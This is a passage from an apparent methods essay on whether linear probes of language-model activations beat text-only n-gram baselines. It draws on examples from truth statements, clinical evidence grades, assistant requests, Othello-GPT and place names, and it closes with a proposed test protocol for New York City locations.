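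Garg applied this kind of test to true and false statements from a 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported that linear probes can tell the two apart. Some of the statements compare two numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four". A baseline that used only word and character n-grams correctly classified 99% of the "larger than" statements and 97% of the "smaller than" ones. It could do this by giving larger numbers higher weights and reversing the weights after "than", which amounts to subtraction. High probe scores on these statements are therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth.

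Garg then trained the baseline on both sets of number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish words and their English translations. Its accuracy fell to 0.49, about chance. The published probes on two Llama-2 models reached 0.97 with the same training and test sets, so they had learned more than the wording of the number comparisons.

Changing the dataset can also reverse a cue. When Garg trained the baseline on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", it got every statement wrong, because a small number after "than" now indicated the opposite answer. The probe on the 13B model was right only 7% of the time, which suggests it had learned something similar. The 70B model's probe reached 55%. Garg doesn't calculate a recovered share in such cases, since a baseline far below chance isn't a meaningful minimum for comparison.

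Probes can also fail when the vocabulary changes. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) probed 22 models for how strong the evidence behind a medical claim is. The claims came with grades from three systems, and the study converted the grades to one four-level scale. On an ordinary split, the probes had a median AUC of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A classifier that used only word and character n-grams scored 78.9, and adding the activations to its output didn't improve the result for any model. When the study trained the probes on two grading systems and tested them on the third, the AUC fell to 52.0.

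Splitting by medical topic was less informative. The median was 58.0, but individual topics ranged from 38.7 to 100. The high scores were on topics where most claims came from one source, so the probe could do well by recognising that source's style.

### Names that point to the wrong place

A test can also use clues that lead to the wrong answer, such as the names of Moscow in Idaho and Cairo in Illinois. These names need an explicit marker, because "Moscow" alone normally means the Russian capital, and a model that placed it there would be interpreting the name correctly. With "Idaho's Moscow", the test measures whether the predictor gives "Idaho" more weight than "Moscow".

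Better examples are names that usually refer to one place but suggest another. Miami University is in Ohio, and Carnac is in Brittany, although its ending is typical of south-western France. A predictor that relies on the usual meaning of "Miami" or "-ac" will get these wrong.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tried this approach on requests to AI assistants. They trained probes to predict three properties of a request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing beyond a lookup, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. They tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests the assistant must check an inventory, but the answer is already in the request.

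The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The text baselines are two classifiers that count words or n-grams and one that uses ready-made sentence vectors.

| Test | Probe | Text baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, all three properties right | 94.0% | 83.3–86.0% |
| Misleading requests, all three properties right | 60.5% | 35.9–38.6% |
| Misleading requests, the property with the misleading clue right | 79.1% | 61.8–62.3% |

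The probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points on the ordinary requests to 22 on the misleading ones, which is good evidence that the probe used more than the patterns available to the baselines. But its accuracy also fell by a third, so the misleading words probably affected it too. The baselines still did better than chance on the targeted property, so the requests were only partly misleading for them.

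Choo and colleagues had GPT-5 write the requests and Claude Sonnet 5 check them, and they fixed the set before testing any probe. This order matters because if a researcher instead picks the names on which an n-gram baseline does worst, that baseline is bound to score badly. Almost any other predictor would then look good in comparison, even one with no information about the places. The researcher could avoid this by using one baseline to choose the names and reporting the score of another that was trained on different items.

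### Matching names on spelling

Carnac and Jarnac are about 300 km apart, but their names differ by one letter and share 9 of their 12 n-grams, so an n-gram baseline will usually predict almost the same location for both. A researcher could collect many such pairs and count how often a predictor puts the more northerly place further north, which guessing would get right half the time.

The names in a pair must not differ in an explicit marker of location. "Iowa's Dallas County" and "Texas's Dallas County" share most of their letters, but the letters that differ name the state. The two places must also be far apart. This rules out many pairs with similar names, because neighbouring villages often have names that differ only in a word such as "Upper" or "Lower". The world dataset contains about 780 million possible pairs, so a search might still find enough suitable ones.

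Tayebi Arasteh tried a matched test on the medical claims, sampling up to 20,000 pairs of claims with different grades and sorting them by how similar their wording was. Tayebi Arasteh planned to focus on near-duplicates, where word counts would be of little use, but the dataset contained almost none. Even among the most similar third of the pairs, the probes put the grades in the right order 8.4 percentage points less often than the word counts did.

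When close pairs are scarce, a researcher can instead balance the dataset so that the clue occurs equally often with each answer. In the medical dataset, strong evidence and true claims tended to go together, and the probes' direction for strong evidence also predicted truth, with an AUC of 84.2. In a balanced set, where the two properties were unrelated, the AUC was 50.4. For headlines, a researcher could include as many articles that mention "2016" from before that year as from after it.

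Adding items can have a similar effect. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied whether a model's activations predict if it will answer correctly. Such tests often combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended. A probe can then succeed by recognising the recent questions, most of which name a year. Text features alone identified the recent questions with 94.0% to 95.2% accuracy, and the probe reached 98.2%. Kazei therefore added 153 obscure questions about earlier events, many of which the model would get wrong. With these included, the probe beat the best text baseline at predicting correct answers by at most 3 percentage points.

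### Why testing the model's knowledge first doesn't solve the problem

Probing only places whose country the model can name correctly may seem safer. *There is a globe in your LLM* (2024), a post by the LessWrong user jacob_drori, used this filter in repeating the world-places experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. jacob_drori dropped the roughly 7,000 of 40,000 places for which the model gave the wrong country. Probes on the rest predicted positions on a globe with an average error of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth.

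A model may guess a place's country from its name, so a correct answer doesn't show that it has learned about the place itself. It can answer correctly for "Iowa's Dallas County" if it has learned that Iowa is in the United States, and for an unfamiliar Polish village if the name looks Polish.

The filter can even increase the share of places whose names hint at their country. Suppose a model has learned nothing about 200 places, half of which have such names. It guesses the right country for 90 of those 100 places and 20 of the others. The filter keeps these 110 places, so the share with hinting names rises from 50% to 82%. An n-gram baseline would probably score higher on these places than on the original 200.

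A stricter filter would keep a place only if the model names its country correctly and a text-only classifier doesn't. The places it kept would have unusual or misleading names, so the result would be weak evidence about places with typical names. Poerner and colleagues used a related idea when they dropped questions whose answers BERT could guess from a person's name.

### Reporting a series of baselines

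A researcher can also leave the names unchanged and fit several baselines, each with more information than the one before. The series might start with explicit markers, then add words for types of place, all other words, and finally the full set of n-grams. This takes little more than computing time, and the gain at each step shows roughly how much the added clues help prediction. The gains depend on the order, since n-grams would also pick up "Brooklyn" if they came first.

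Garg used such a series for Othello-GPT, with squares labelled black, white or empty and baselines that again ignored flipped discs.

| Information in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | Recovered share, linear probe | Recovered share, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Also the most recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

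The linear probe's accuracy was 0.74 in every comparison. It seems to have recovered a third of the available information when compared with the simplest baseline, but it does worse than the most complete baseline. How much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline would not have been visible with only one. The scores for places and dates could be just as sensitive to this choice.

### What a low baseline can't rule out

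All these designs treat a low text-only score as a sign that the names no longer give the answer away. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that this can be wrong. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers often check such data by giving a classifier only the second sentence. A high score means the data contain unintended clues, and researchers may take a low score to mean that the data are sound.

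Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI for which that conclusion would be clearly wrong. They copied each pair three times, once for each answer, and replaced the first sentence with the answer. A classifier that receives only the second sentence can do no better than chance, but one that receives both can find the answer in the first. In another version, they put one code word in each sentence, so that only the combination of the two words revealed the answer.

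They found a milder form of this problem in the real data. A classifier that received only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, cutting errors by 15%. For example, people near a camera in the training data were usually smiling, so the noun "camera" helped the classifier correctly label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction.

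An n-gram baseline for names uses the whole string, but it can still miss information that depends on a combination of clues. For example, 86th Street is north of 9th Street in Manhattan but south of it in Brooklyn. A ridge regression can't represent both patterns, so its low score could suggest that street numbers are useless, even though they are very informative when combined with the borough name.

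*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding flaws in such datasets, likewise warns that a near-chance baseline doesn't guarantee that the data is free of clues. Feng and colleagues add that nobody can list every shortcut in advance. They point to SWAG, a dataset whose builders chose wrong answers that would fool a set of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model, solved it easily. Misleading place names chosen with a weak baseline could fail in the same way.

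*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes changing part of the input and observing the prediction to check whether a model uses a clue. For place names, a researcher could change "Iowa's Dallas County" to "Ohio's Dallas County". Ohio has no Dallas County, so if the probe's prediction moves to Ohio, the probe must be following the state name.

### A protocol for New York City

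New York is a good candidate for these designs because the n-grams' R² of 0.33 is so close to the largest model's 0.359. A researcher could run the comparisons below to find out what the probe uses. One of them needs a new split, and the rest can use the released split by complex.

Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's scores, and the test names should be chosen before then too. Each time, the researcher would fit one predictor on the n-grams, one on the activations, and one on both. Resampling whole complexes would give a confidence interval for each difference between the predictors' scores.

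| Comparison | One possible outcome | The other possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A series of baselines: borough names, then numbers, then combinations of the two, then all words and n-grams | The markers alone reach about 0.33, so they can account for the whole baseline score | The markers fall well short, so neighbourhoods, street names or spelling supply much of the score |
| N-grams with and without the activations, on all places | The activations raise the score, so they contain information the baseline lacks | The score stays the same, so a linear probe finds nothing to add |
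| The same comparison, only on places whose names have no borough or number | The activations raise the score, so their contribution isn't limited to these markers | They add nothing, so any gain on the full dataset probably comes from better use of the markers |
| The probe with borough names and numbers deleted, compared with deleting unrelated words | The two scores are similar, so the probe doesn't need the markers | The score falls much further without the markers, so the probe uses them or the model needs them to identify the place |
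| Markers deleted, and no neighbourhood or street name in both training and test | The baseline falls to about zero and the probe stays clearly above it, so the probe uses more than shared words | Both fall to about zero, which settles nothing |
| Misleading names, such as Manhattan Beach in Brooklyn and Manhattan College in the Bronx | Most predictions are closer to the true borough, so other information outweighs the name | Most are closer to Manhattan, so the probe follows the name |

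Two scores near zero on the new split would be inconclusive because the split also removes useful training data. If every place with "Flushing" in its name is in the test set, the probe has few training examples from that part of Queens and could fail there even if the model represented the city's layout accurately.

The misleading names may be too few for a firm answer. If the researcher found 30 and the probe put 20 of them closer to the true borough, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 81%, which includes chance.

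If the probe keeps a clear lead, the researcher should repeat the comparisons with static word vectors as the baseline, since word associations alone could also place Manhattan Beach in Brooklyn. Vectors for individual places, like those Barenholtz took from Wikipedia, would be the hardest baseline to beat, but many of New York's schools and bridges are too obscure to have their own vectors.
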